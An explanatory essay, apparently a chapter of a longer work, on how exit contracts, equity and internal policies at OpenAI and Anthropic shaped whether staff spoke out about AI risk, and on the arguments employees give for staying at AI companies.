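Clause 14 had no end date and no exception for true statements. It did have exceptions for obeying court orders and for rights that people can't legally sign away. A former employee could therefore answer a regulator's questions but could not safely write a critical blog post.

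Suppose Ruth had resigned from OpenAI after two years. She would have forfeited her unvested shares, and she stood to lose her $1 million in vested shares unless she signed the exit agreement. Even after signing, she would have had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI until she had sold all her shares, because the Aestas agreement let the company decide who could sell in a tender offer. OpenAI could also buy out a former employee at any time for what it called fair market value.

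Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Fallout*, reports that a company lawyer refused to give one employee more than seven days to sign the exit contract and discouraged them from consulting their own lawyer, although OpenAI gave way when people insisted. He also reports that when staff objected to the threat to cancel their equity, the company warned instead that they might miss future tender offers. Someone who drafts such contracts for a living told Mowshowitz that employees with equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, but that a seven-day deadline was highly unusual and unfair.

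The ban might not have survived a legal challenge. Clause 1 offered people something they had already earned, and a contract generally needs each side to give something new. But to test this, a former employee would have had to go to private arbitration, where the loser paid the winner's legal fees.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, quit in April 2024. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Exodus* (2024), he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI). He refused to sign the release, even though he believed refusing would cost him his equity, which made up 85% of his family's net worth.

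Gantt puts that equity at about $1.7 million, while other reports give nearly $2 million. Both figures are estimates because the units had no market price, and the second may be the first rounded up. Someone may also have confused the equity with the family's total wealth. If $1.7 million was 85% of that wealth, the total was $2 million, and refusing would have left them with $300,000.

In the end Kokotajlo kept his units, because OpenAI announced after the contracts became public that it had not cancelled anyone's. Mowshowitz could only guess that OpenAI would also let Kokotajlo sell them.

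Because Kokotajlo had signed nothing, the secrecy clause did not stop him from talking about the offer he had turned down. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed such agreements. If each of 500 departing employees had independently had a 1% chance of refusing and speaking out, the chance that the agreements stayed secret would have been below 1%, so such refusals must have been very rare.

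The people who signed were not necessarily unusually greedy. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked who would pay millions of dollars for the right to say more critical things on Twitter. Most of those who signed also couldn't know that others disliked the terms, because nobody could discuss them. Kokotajlo alone bore what he then understood to be the cost of refusing, and several hundred other people benefited from his refusal.

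### What the executives knew

Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024) revealed the terms of the exit contracts on the news site Vox on May 17, days after Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety research, resigned. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and never would. He added that the provision allowing this should not have been in any document, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post).

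A few days later, Piper published documents that made this harder to believe. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, the documents showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat. Altman's signature is on the Aestas agreement, and the release names Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, as the company's signatory. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February and begun updating its paperwork in April. Mowshowitz points out that Lightcap signed documents with similar language as late as April 29.

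Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew about the threat, because chief executives sign long agreements that they haven't read closely. But in a 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had by then moved to its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). The declaration accompanied a brief that former employees had offered in Musk's lawsuit. The judge declined to accept the brief, without deciding whether Markov was right, because it made factual claims that did not help with the legal questions at hand (*Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*).

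OpenAI's reversal was quick and fairly broad. It wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units or enforce the non-disparagement terms, and it removed those terms from its standard paperwork. Mowshowitz objected that the company had kept control of tender offers and had said only that it did not "intend" to enforce the old agreements, which was not a binding promise. Under the release, only a document signed by both sides could change the terms.

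OpenAI did not release former employees from non-disparagement agreements that were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage them. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Piper wrote that these included Sutskever's and probably those of Anthropic's leaders, many of whom had worked at OpenAI. If so, a contract may still have been part of the reason they were polite about OpenAI after it had released the others.

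### How to read the silence of former staff

Suppose 100 people leave a company. Half have serious criticisms, half are content, and 20 from each group would say so publicly if they could. A contract then silences all but one of the critics.

| | Free to speak | Bound by the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Public critics | 20 | 1 |
| Public supporters | 20 | 20 |
| Silent | 60 | 79 |
| Critics among the silent | 30 (50%) | 49 (62%) |

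An outsider would hear twenty supporters for every critic, even though opinion was evenly divided and every supporter was sincere, because the contract kept critics from speaking. Praise of OpenAI by former staff before May 2024 therefore deserves much less weight, even when nobody has reason to doubt the person giving it. Nor is it evidence of agreement with the company that other former staff said nothing.

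William Saunders's case shows how misleading silence could be. He had worked for three years on controlling advanced AI. When he resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 and was asked why, he answered "no comment". That September, he told a Senate committee, "I lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI" (Saunders, 2024).

But the contract was only one of the things that kept people quiet. Saunders had planned to leave quietly anyway, to avoid causing trouble for colleagues who thought it worth staying. He says the exit terms destroyed what trust remained, and the contract may have helped turn him into a public critic.

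Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who then led research at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had signed the release and could not recall weighing the financial penalties. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Barnes named stronger pressures: ordinary confidentiality agreements, the wish to be seen as a neutral expert, and the informal power of AI companies, which could stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends. These pressures continued after May 2024 and exist at other companies too.

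After OpenAI withdrew the contract, some people spoke, including Gretchen Krueger, who had resigned three days before Piper's report and soon published her reasons. Most of the others said nothing, and when the LessWrong post appeared, only five people had even confirmed that OpenAI had released them. This may mean that the contract was not the main obstacle to criticism. But one former employee explained that the email lifted the ban on criticism but apparently not the ban on mentioning it, and asked for permission before saying anything. The silence after the withdrawal is therefore ambiguous too, and it would be a mistake to count 500 quiet people as secret dissenters.

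Mowshowitz suggests that Altman's dismissal in November 2023 might have lasted if former employees had been free to describe their experiences of him. They could at least have supplied some of the examples the board withheld. But the people who threatened to resign were current staff, who had their own experience of Altman and a share sale to protect. It's doubtful that stories from former colleagues would have changed many of their minds in the five days before he was reinstated.

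### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI workers and two were from Google DeepMind, according to Robins-Early's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*. Six signed anonymously, including four current OpenAI employees. As TechRepublic noted, no current OpenAI employee signed by name. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who did.

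The signatories argued that existing protection for whistleblowers was too narrow, because it mostly covered people who reported illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal. (Lawmakers have since begun to fill this gap.) They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risk, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other earned benefits.
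2. Set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body.
3. Support open criticism by letting staff raise such concerns in public too, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had largely granted the first request two weeks earlier. The second was meant for cases like that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, the safety researcher who had declined to sign the staff letter for Altman. By his account, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises, Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about OpenAI's poor security and sent it to the board after a serious incident. He says the company reprimanded him for this, later dismissed him for leaking information, and told him it would not have dismissed him if not for the memo.

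The fourth request was the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who sincerely misjudged a risk could publish embarrassing internal discussions and expect protection. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders tried to limit this problem by distinguishing trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal debates about safety. The signatories also accepted that staff should first use an anonymous internal process, once an adequate one existed.

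OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest" AI systems and agreed that rigorous debate was important. Google declined to comment. Neither company adopted the four commitments in response.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the accusations accompanying the letter were thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Confidentiality may well explain the lack of detail. By June most of the signatories could criticise OpenAI but still could not publish the internal evidence that would have made their criticism persuasive, so the public had to take both their claims and the company's assurances on trust.

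In July 2024 it emerged that anonymous whistleblowers had also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They accused OpenAI of illegally discouraging staff from reporting to the authorities, partly by making them give up whistleblower rewards and seek the company's consent before disclosing confidential information. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

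The release partly supports the complaint. Clause 12 barred people from disclosing confidential information without the chief operating officer's written consent. Clause 5 made them give up any money from a government case, such as the share of large penalties that the SEC pays successful whistleblowers. But clause 5 also stated that nothing in it stopped them from giving information to federal agencies. That might have reassured a lawyer more than an employee with seven days to sign. No outcome of the complaint is publicly known.

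### Anthropic's own terms

At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the site that Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. Nanda confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed one after six months at the company in 2022, in return for a cash payment. He had no equity to lose, saw "nothing shady" in the offer and never seriously considered turning it down, but later regretted undervaluing his "ability to speak freely".

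Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity. He said it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since June 1 because they conflicted with its mission. Anyone who had signed such an agreement could now say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. It also released Nanda from the terms completely, on request.

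McCandlish wrote that some earlier Anthropic agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this false, and another former employee said their agreement had explicitly forbidden it. McCandlish then said Anthropic was not denying that secret agreements had existed. Other readers asked why Anthropic had said nothing in May, during the public discussion of OpenAI's contracts.

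Anthropic's terms were much less coercive than OpenAI's. Someone who refused to sign gave up severance pay they had not yet earned, whereas OpenAI threatened to take what people already owned. Companies also commonly attach both secrecy and non-disparagement clauses to severance pay. But the secrecy still made the silence of former Anthropic staff harder to interpret, though on a smaller scale than at OpenAI, because outsiders could not tell who had signed.

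### Saunders on how people accept dangerous decisions

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders later tried to work out how well-meaning people at AI companies come to accept decisions that endanger everyone. Saunders begins with the Manhattan Project, which many physicists joined to stop Hitler from getting the atomic bomb first. Most kept working after it was clear that Germany had failed to build one, and Saunders fears having been someone who would have done the same.

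The essay states the replacement argument more precisely. Alice is racing Bob, and she does something harmful to improve her chance of winning because she thinks the world would be better off if she won. This reasoning can be sound, but Alice needs to know how much difference her action makes and how much worse Bob would be. Suppose the action adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe and raises her chance of winning from 40% to 45%. If a win for Bob would be 10 points riskier than a win for her, her better odds reduce the risk by only half a point (5% of 10), so the action increases the risk overall even though she is safer than Bob. Saunders would want the benefits to be perhaps ten times the risks, to allow for mistakes.

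Most of the remedies in the essay are for people who can't trust their own judgement. It says racers should write down in advance what would make them stop, keep checking how close their rivals really are, and involve people who have no money or power at stake. Saunders counts safety researchers among the biased, because someone who has spent years making a system safe will struggle to think critically about how it might fail. Writing the rules down first is like reading the testimony in the lawsuit experiment before learning one's side. Saunders settled on these principles before reading Anthropic's position on a Californian safety bill, to see more clearly where the two conflicted.

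The essay's example from OpenAI is a policy that ranked AI systems by danger. The top level, "Critical", covered systems that could help cause millions of deaths. The first draft did not rule out releasing one. When staff objected, a senior executive asked whether they couldn't imagine a situation in which they would want to release a Critical system. A dangerous system might conceivably help defend against a worse one, but Saunders was disturbed by the idea that OpenAI would make this judgement for the rest of the world.

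The objectors won a commitment from OpenAI not to release such systems without first reducing the danger, but the chief executive could still overrule the internal advisers on whether it had done so. Saunders also noticed that the exit contracts would let the company dismiss an adviser who disagreed, then use their equity to stop them from telling anyone.

This is one former employee's recollection, and we can't tell from it whether the executive was rationalising or asking in good faith. Saunders advises people who can no longer uphold their principles at work that leaving is the safest default. But by the time the essay appeared, many or perhaps all of the people who spoke up in that discussion had left OpenAI, so fewer remained to object the next time.

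## Why staff at OpenAI and Anthropic say they stay

Most people who stay at an AI company never publicly explain why. The fullest accounts come from employees who worry about AI risk and post on forums whose readers share that worry, so these accounts describe an unusual group. They are still more informative than company statements, because the writers answer critics and admit things a press office would not.

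### An OpenAI employee's view of colleagues

In replies to *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an OpenAI employee who posts as leogao guessed that the vast majority of people at the company don't consider extinction a serious danger, and that probably most don't really take AGI seriously either. No employee could know more than a fraction of the others, though, because by leogao's account OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year.

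leogao thinks selection is very real. Many people who fear extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and those who care a lot and join anyway often become very stressed and leave, largely because of the stress. Others go because they feel sidelined. Dismissal is rare. leogao could name only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such fears, Leopold Aschenbrenner, and called the circumstances complicated. Other employees had done as much about the danger as Aschenbrenner and kept their jobs.

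If that is right, the threat of dismissal that silenced Ruth and Omar explains little at OpenAI. But a company doesn't need to fire people who choose to leave, and it can redirect the work of those who stay. According to leogao, a safety project gets far more support if it also makes models more capable or prevents an embarrassing failure in the current product. Researchers therefore drift towards making today's ChatGPT behave well and away from working on how to control AGI.

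leogao also doubts that money keeps senior people there. Many of them want to achieve something great in their field, enjoy writing code, or like being part of something important. Very capable people who care mainly about money tend to quit after a few years, in leogao's view, and either retire or start a company.

Another participant called it insane that the heads of AI companies say in public that their products could cause human extinction, most of their staff apparently don't believe it, and the two groups work side by side without settling the question. The participant asked whether there was a taboo on discussing it. leogao thought no taboo was necessary, since few Amazon employees have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones, and people at OpenAI likewise care about their pay, their families and whether their colleagues are pleasant. The critic replied that OpenAI had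 not started out that way, and that the company was partly responsible for the indifference because people with strong views on safety had left.

On leogao's account, most OpenAI staff have little to rationalise, since someone who doesn't believe in a danger needs no excuse for ignoring it. But leogao also says that people "absolutely do argue" that if they didn't build AGI, someone else would. Some may believe this, while others may just be giving a worried friend the standard answer, which would be closer to indifference. Many OpenAI and Anthropic employees doubted in late 2026 that their employers' strongest models were safe to release, so either staff had become more worried as the models improved, or leogao had underestimated how many were worried all along.

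### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he wrote about how advanced AI might seek power. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic design Claude's character and the written principles behind it. He explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one of the frankest accounts published by an employee of any AI company.

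He still feared the technology. He put the chance that it would destroy humanity's entire future at 10% or more, and he thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic would play an important role in that. He wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He thought nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and he summarised the existing plan as getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem. In his view, the medical and economic benefits did not justify the danger, so the only viable defence of trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might build it anyway.

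Carlsmith's case for Anthropic starts from what a frontier company can do more easily than anyone else. It can test safety methods on the most advanced models and publish the results, show governments alarming model behaviour, set an example for the industry, and argue for regulation with the authority of a company that would have to obey it. Carlsmith judged Anthropic unusually likely to do these things. He expected their value to outweigh the harm Anthropic did by intensifying the race, and he felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic.

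He acknowledged weaknesses in this reasoning. If Anthropic didn't exist, its employees would be doing other work, some of which might be more useful. He was also wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would be very expensive.

Carlsmith did not think his decision depended on whether Anthropic was good for the world. Someone who joins an organisation normally adds to what it already does, so joining a harmful one usually does harm. But a particular job can do good even at a harmful organisation, and he thought some people doing safety work at companies worse than Anthropic were right to be there. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes his position harder to refute, because proof that Anthropic did more harm than good would not by itself give him a reason to leave.

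Some people who fear AI think they should work only on restraining the companies, from outside. Carlsmith supports restraint, including a global halt to building superintelligence until people understand how to do it safely. But he replied that a pause mostly buys time for safety research, which somebody has to do, and that evidence of danger from inside a company can help bring one about. Others complained that Anthropic already employed too many of the field's safety researchers. Carlsmith called this a real concern and accepted that he was adding to it.

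### What he could publish, and what might change his mind

Before accepting the job, Carlsmith negotiated what he could write. Anthropic must approve anything he writes specifically about his work there, such as the design of Claude's principles. He may write about everything else, including AI, without approval if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still keeps the communications staff informally updated on his plans. He said that being unable to write what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

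This arrangement is much better than the exit contracts that OpenAI used until 2024, but Anthropic can still veto what Carlsmith publishes about Claude's principles, the subject he will know most about. He acknowledged that informal pressure could also restrict him. One reader asked why he had not signed a public statement on superintelligence. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed it, so working for one of these companies evidently did not prevent people from signing.

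Carlsmith also expected the company to affect his judgement. He called people "quite epistemically permeable", meaning they absorb the views around them. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic. His best protection was that he had worked out and published most of his views on AI before he joined, much as some people in the lawsuit experiment read the testimony before they learned which side they were on. He declined to promise that his views would never move towards his colleagues', since he might learn something true from them.

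In November 2025 he thought he was substantially more worried about losing control of AI than the typical Anthropic employee or leader, and probably more in favour of regulation. Readers can use his post as a baseline, and ask what he has learned if he sounds much more relaxed in a few years. He also hoped that if he concluded that working there was wrong, he would admit the mistake and leave, although he thought he was more likely to leave for a better opportunity.

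### The dispute over equity

In the comments, a reader whom Carlsmith addressed as Adam asked why Carlsmith would accept shares when he would be helping to evaluate Claude's character. Adam argued that the evaluation might one day imply that further training or release was unsafe, and that the shares would lose a huge amount of value if Carlsmith said so. He thought refusing the shares was one of the most basic precautions for such a job.

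An Anthropic employee who owned shares answered first. The employee had pledged half of them to charity, and gave several reasons for thinking that the rest hardly mattered:

- When arguing inside Anthropic for something commercially costly, the employee never noticed thinking about the shares.
- Someone whom money steered would have put much more effort into reducing their taxes.
- Friends, colleagues and a secure, high-status job distorted people's judgement far more. Even the choice between living in Berkeley and San Francisco probably had ten times as much effect on a person's views as equity did.

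A reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so never consciously thinking about the money is poor evidence that it has no effect. The advisers in the company-valuation experiment by Moore and colleagues, for example, underestimated how much their role had biased them. The Anthropic employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take the claim on trust, and listed several other biases, including not wanting to hurt people's feelings and enjoying being in the know.

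The same experiment partly supports the employee's main point, since how the advisers were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates. But the payments were only a few dollars, so the result is weak evidence about a person with $10 million in one company's stock. Companies that avoided whistleblowing had higher option grants, which suggests that large holdings may matter.

Another participant thought the comparison led to the wrong conclusion, and that if social surroundings are the bigger problem, safety staff should refuse the shares and also plan how to resist their colleagues' influence. This seems right, and refusing shares is much easier than finding new friends, so it may be worth doing even if it removes only a small part of the bias.

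A warning from someone who owns shares goes against that person's interest, which should make it more believable. One participant in the discussion expected such warnings to persuade people inside the company, where an employee can tell colleagues that caution will cost all of them money. They are less persuasive outside, because many people believe that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, so the public would find an employee with no shares more convincing.

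One reader wondered whether people should have such a job at all if owning shares could sway their judgement. Another replied that AI risk is so hard to measure that it will rarely be obvious when survival is at stake, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous.

Carlsmith conceded more than his colleague had. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing equity would largely remove it. He thought the shares might bias his beliefs, or that he might see the danger clearly and still prefer to be rich. He weighed these risks against how much he could donate, and against his own freedom, security, help for his family and perhaps children. He decided to accept the shares for now and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. It's hard to call this a rationalisation, since he openly gave self-interest as one of his reasons.

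He also considered a general rule. An AI company could pay everyone in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash at the same total value. If it paid safety staff less, good researchers who cared about money would choose other teams.

Anthropic already follows Adam's principle in one part of its structure. The independent trust that elects most of its board is meant to consist of "financially disinterested trustees", according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before its shares began trading. The company evidently thinks that people who oversee it should not profit from its success. No such rule applies to the employees who test its models and decide how Claude should behave, though they supply much of the information on which that oversight depends.

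### Why pledged shares are still a stake

A donor who has pledged shares can't spend them, but the charities receive more if the price rises. Anthropic adds to this effect by matching its employees' donations. According to an employee who commented on Carlsmith's post, the company matches donations from relatively early employees three to one, on up to half of their equity, and donations from later employees one to one, on up to a quarter.

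Suppose Ruth worked at Anthropic and owned 40,000 fully vested shares worth $50 each. In the table, the company matches her gift in shares, and the price then halves before anyone can sell.

| | No pledge | Pledges a quarter, matched 1:1 | Pledges half, matched 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Ruth keeps | 40,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Shares for her charities | 0 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Ruth's loss | $1,000,000 | $750,000 | $500,000 |
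| Her charities' loss | $0 | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |

The larger pledge halves what Ruth personally stands to lose if the share price falls, but the combined stake of Ruth and the causes she supports rises from 40,000 shares to 100,000. If she thinks the money will save lives, she may find it harder to say something that lowers the price than if she had kept everything for herself. She could tell herself that speaking up would cost the poor $2 million, a motive that is harder to recognise than a selfish one.

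The employee who had pledged half their equity made a related point in defence of owning shares. Many colleagues want to fund the same causes and together hold vastly more stock, so this employee would have nearly as strong a charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed even if they owned none. This is a fairly good defence of one person's shares, but it means that the conflict of interest extends beyond shareholders to the organisations that hope to receive their money. Some of those organisations work on AI risk, and the public relies on them to criticise Anthropic.

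Anthropic's founders promised to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reports that the company listed charitable giving as a non-cash expense in the figures it gave prospective investors. A charity can reduce its dependence on the share price by selling donated stock as soon as it is allowed to, and a donor worried about bias could ask it to.

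### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading in November 2026. Cameron values employees' 2.9 billion options and other share awards at over $270 billion at that price. They lost about $26 billion in value when the price fell the next day.

Staff could sell only a small part of this straight away. In the company's securities filing, the 10% cap on first-day sales covered the combined holdings of a group that also included former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch took the later release dates from the prospectus:

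| When holders may sell | Shares released | Value at the $83 listing price |
|---|---|---|
| First trading day | Up to 315 million | $26 billion |
| December 15 | Up to 303 million | $25 billion |
| January 5 | 303 million | $25 billion |
| January 19 | 353 million | $29 billion |
| February 2 | 353 million | $29 billion |
| Two trading days after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion | $141 billion |

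The first row covers the staff group. Staff own only some of the shares in the December to February batches, which include a class held mainly by business partners. Further batches unlock after each set of quarterly results until no shares remain locked up. Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Staff are therefore richer than ever on paper, but their wealth still depends heavily on the share price. The coming year will be a useful test of whether money keeps people at Anthropic or keeps them quiet. If it does, resignations and public criticism should increase once they can sell. The release dates should make little difference if friends, status and belief in the mission matter more, as the employee with the pledge claimed. Many employees will still have unvested shares to lose, which weakens the test, but researchers could compare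 those who have vested almost everything with those who have not.

### The promise Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic's staff have often pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy as evidence that their company is different. The policy, first published in 2023, sorted AI models into safety levels by how dangerous they were and set out the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised that if a model reached a level before the required safeguards were ready, it would pause training until they were.

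The company had already loosened parts of this before Carlsmith joined. Critics complained that it trained models at the third safety level without having defined the tests that would warn of the fourth, and that it narrowed a rule on protecting models from theft so that it no longer covered theft by employees with direct access to them. Carlsmith had not studied these changes in detail and thought they might be reasonable, but he took them as a sign that voluntary policies were unreliable, especially as competition increased.

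In February 2026, three months after his post, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on risk and a list of safety goals. The policy still allowed for delaying development, but only if Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and its leaders saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

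Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, defended the change by saying that Anthropic stopping while competitors continued would not help anyone. Critics objected that Anthropic had withdrawn a safety promise during fierce competition, when such promises are most needed. Chris Painter of the testing nonprofit METR liked the new emphasis on public reporting but worried that without sharp thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

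Kaplan's defence is the replacement argument applied to a whole company. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, so having rivals doesn't by itself explain why it changed its mind. A defender can answer that in 2023 Anthropic could hope that other companies would copy the policy or that governments would make it law, and that by 2026 neither had happened to the extent needed. That would be a good reason to change one's mind, but someone looking for a reason to keep training models could give the same answer.

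Employees' earlier writing helps to tell these apart. In November 2025 Carlsmith already thought that Anthropic should not necessarily shut down alone, and wished he were more confident that it would drop out of the race when it should. A person with those views could accept the February change without revising them. An employee who had joined because of the promise to pause, and then found its removal sensible as soon as management announced it, would be a much better example of rationalisation. It also helps to ask, as Loewenstein's work suggests, whether Anthropic's staff would have accepted the same explanation from OpenAI.

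Anthropic's October filing gave Mowshowitz the impression that the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. As he reads it, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic has since pointed to a delay in training one of its models. That is evidence against the harshest version of his view, but a short delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause the company once promised.

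### When the replacement argument holds

Staff at rival AI companies can't all be right that theirs is the most careful, though staff at one of them may be. Outsiders learn very little from hearing staff say so. Suppose there are four companies, and 90% of staff at the most careful one believe it is the most careful, while 80% of staff at each of the others believe the same of theirs. An outsider who starts by giving each company a 25% chance of being the most careful should raise that to about 27% for a company after hearing one of its employees vouch for it. Even a sincere, carefully reasoned belief would hardly change the estimate, because staff at the other companies believe the same of theirs nearly as often. Hiring alone could produce this pattern, just as it can produce a workforce with unusually low estimates of AI risk.

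Examining the argument's three claims gives better evidence. They are that the work would happen anyway, that whoever did it instead would be less careful, and that taking part does less harm than the extra care prevents.

The first claim has good evidence behind it when a customer is looking for a supplier. Palantir took over Project Maven after Google left, and when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI and then Google signed deals of their own. The evidence is weaker for frontier research, which few companies can do. If one of them stopped, the others might feel less pressure to hurry, and they could no longer learn from its discoveries.

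The Pentagon dispute also supports the second claim, at least for military work. Anthropic kept its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons at a real cost to its business, and the companies that replaced it accepted looser terms. This is stronger evidence than any number of statements by staff, because a careless company would be unlikely to do the same. The February policy change is evidence against that claim. Neither event is enough to tell how Anthropic would behave with a model that was extremely dangerous and extremely profitable.

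The third claim is the hardest to check. Let w be the careful company's chance of winning the race, d the difference in risk between its winning and a rival's winning, and r the risk that its presence adds by making everyone hurry. Taking part reduces the overall risk only if

w × d > r

If the careful company has a 40% chance of winning the race and a rival's victory would be 5 percentage points riskier, the company's greater care reduces the risk by 2 points on average. But its presence also makes the race more hasty, which adds risk whoever wins. If that adds more than 2 points, the company makes the world more dangerous, even if it is the most careful in the industry. Carlsmith accepts that this could be true of Anthropic but thinks, without much confidence, that it isn't.

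The argument that someone else would do the work anyway gives an individual employee a positive reason to stay only if her replacement would be about as skilled and noticeably less careful. If an equally skilled and equally careful engineer would replace her within a month, her resignation would prevent no harm, but her staying would do no particular good either, so she couldn't use the argument to claim that she is protecting the world. A less careful replacement is a plausible concern for someone who decides which safety tests a model must pass, but much less so for someone who makes its training run faster.

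The argument deserves belief in a particular case if the employee can name decisions they changed and colleagues who disagree with them confirm it. It also helps if the employee wrote down in advance what would make them leave and the company has not done it. Former staff who have sold their shares could say whether they still rank the company above its rivals. Carlsmith met part of this standard by publishing his doubts and some of his conditions before he started. Most people who use the argument have published neither, so outsiders can't check whether it was their reason for staying or something they thought of later.

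## Internal reporting channels and whistleblower law

Staff who stay at an AI company to make it safer need someone with power to listen when they object. Leopold Aschenbrenner took his memo about OpenAI's poor security to the board, and the company dismissed him in April 2024.

The memo argued that foreign spies might steal OpenAI's models or research secrets. The company said it dismissed him for a leak. On a podcast that June, he said the leak consisted of asking three outside researchers to comment on a document about future safety measures. He says he had removed the sensitive parts, that colleagues often shared such documents, and that the company told him the memo was the deciding factor. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

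Both accounts could be partly true. Companies commonly dismiss people for sharing confidential documents, and a company that wants to dismiss a critic can also use a real breach of the rules to do it. It would help to know whether OpenAI dismissed other people who shared similar documents but had not complained to the board, but nobody has published that comparison. Only Aschenbrenner has described what the company told him.

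A more recent dismissal is just as hard to judge. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her firing was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation.

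### Where a report goes

OpenAI published a three-page reporting policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page one in January 2026. Anthropic published part of its policy in December 2025. Google DeepMind relies on the code of conduct for all Google staff and on internal policies it has not released.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a safety report | The compliance team | The executive in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy | A manager, human resources or Google's compliance staff |
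| Can it be anonymous? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it reach the board? | If the compliance team passes it on | A report about that executive goes to the president, who is also a director | No published route for AI safety |
| Is the policy public? | Yes | Only the part on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Only the general code |

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats misconduct and AI safety concerns separately. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and to give an update within 30. It sets no such deadlines for safety concerns. The compliance team discusses these with experts. It may conclude that the right people have already made the decision, or pass the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation.

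Under the policy, staff who dislike a decision should also consider whether colleagues made it in good faith and after real debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is reasonable advice for a company where experts disagree every day, but it also gives a worried employee an easy reason to drop the matter.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the new policy at least partly addressed eight of them. It found no right of appeal, no direct route to the safety committee for someone unhappy with the outcome, and no clear sign that employees could enforce the promise of protection in court.

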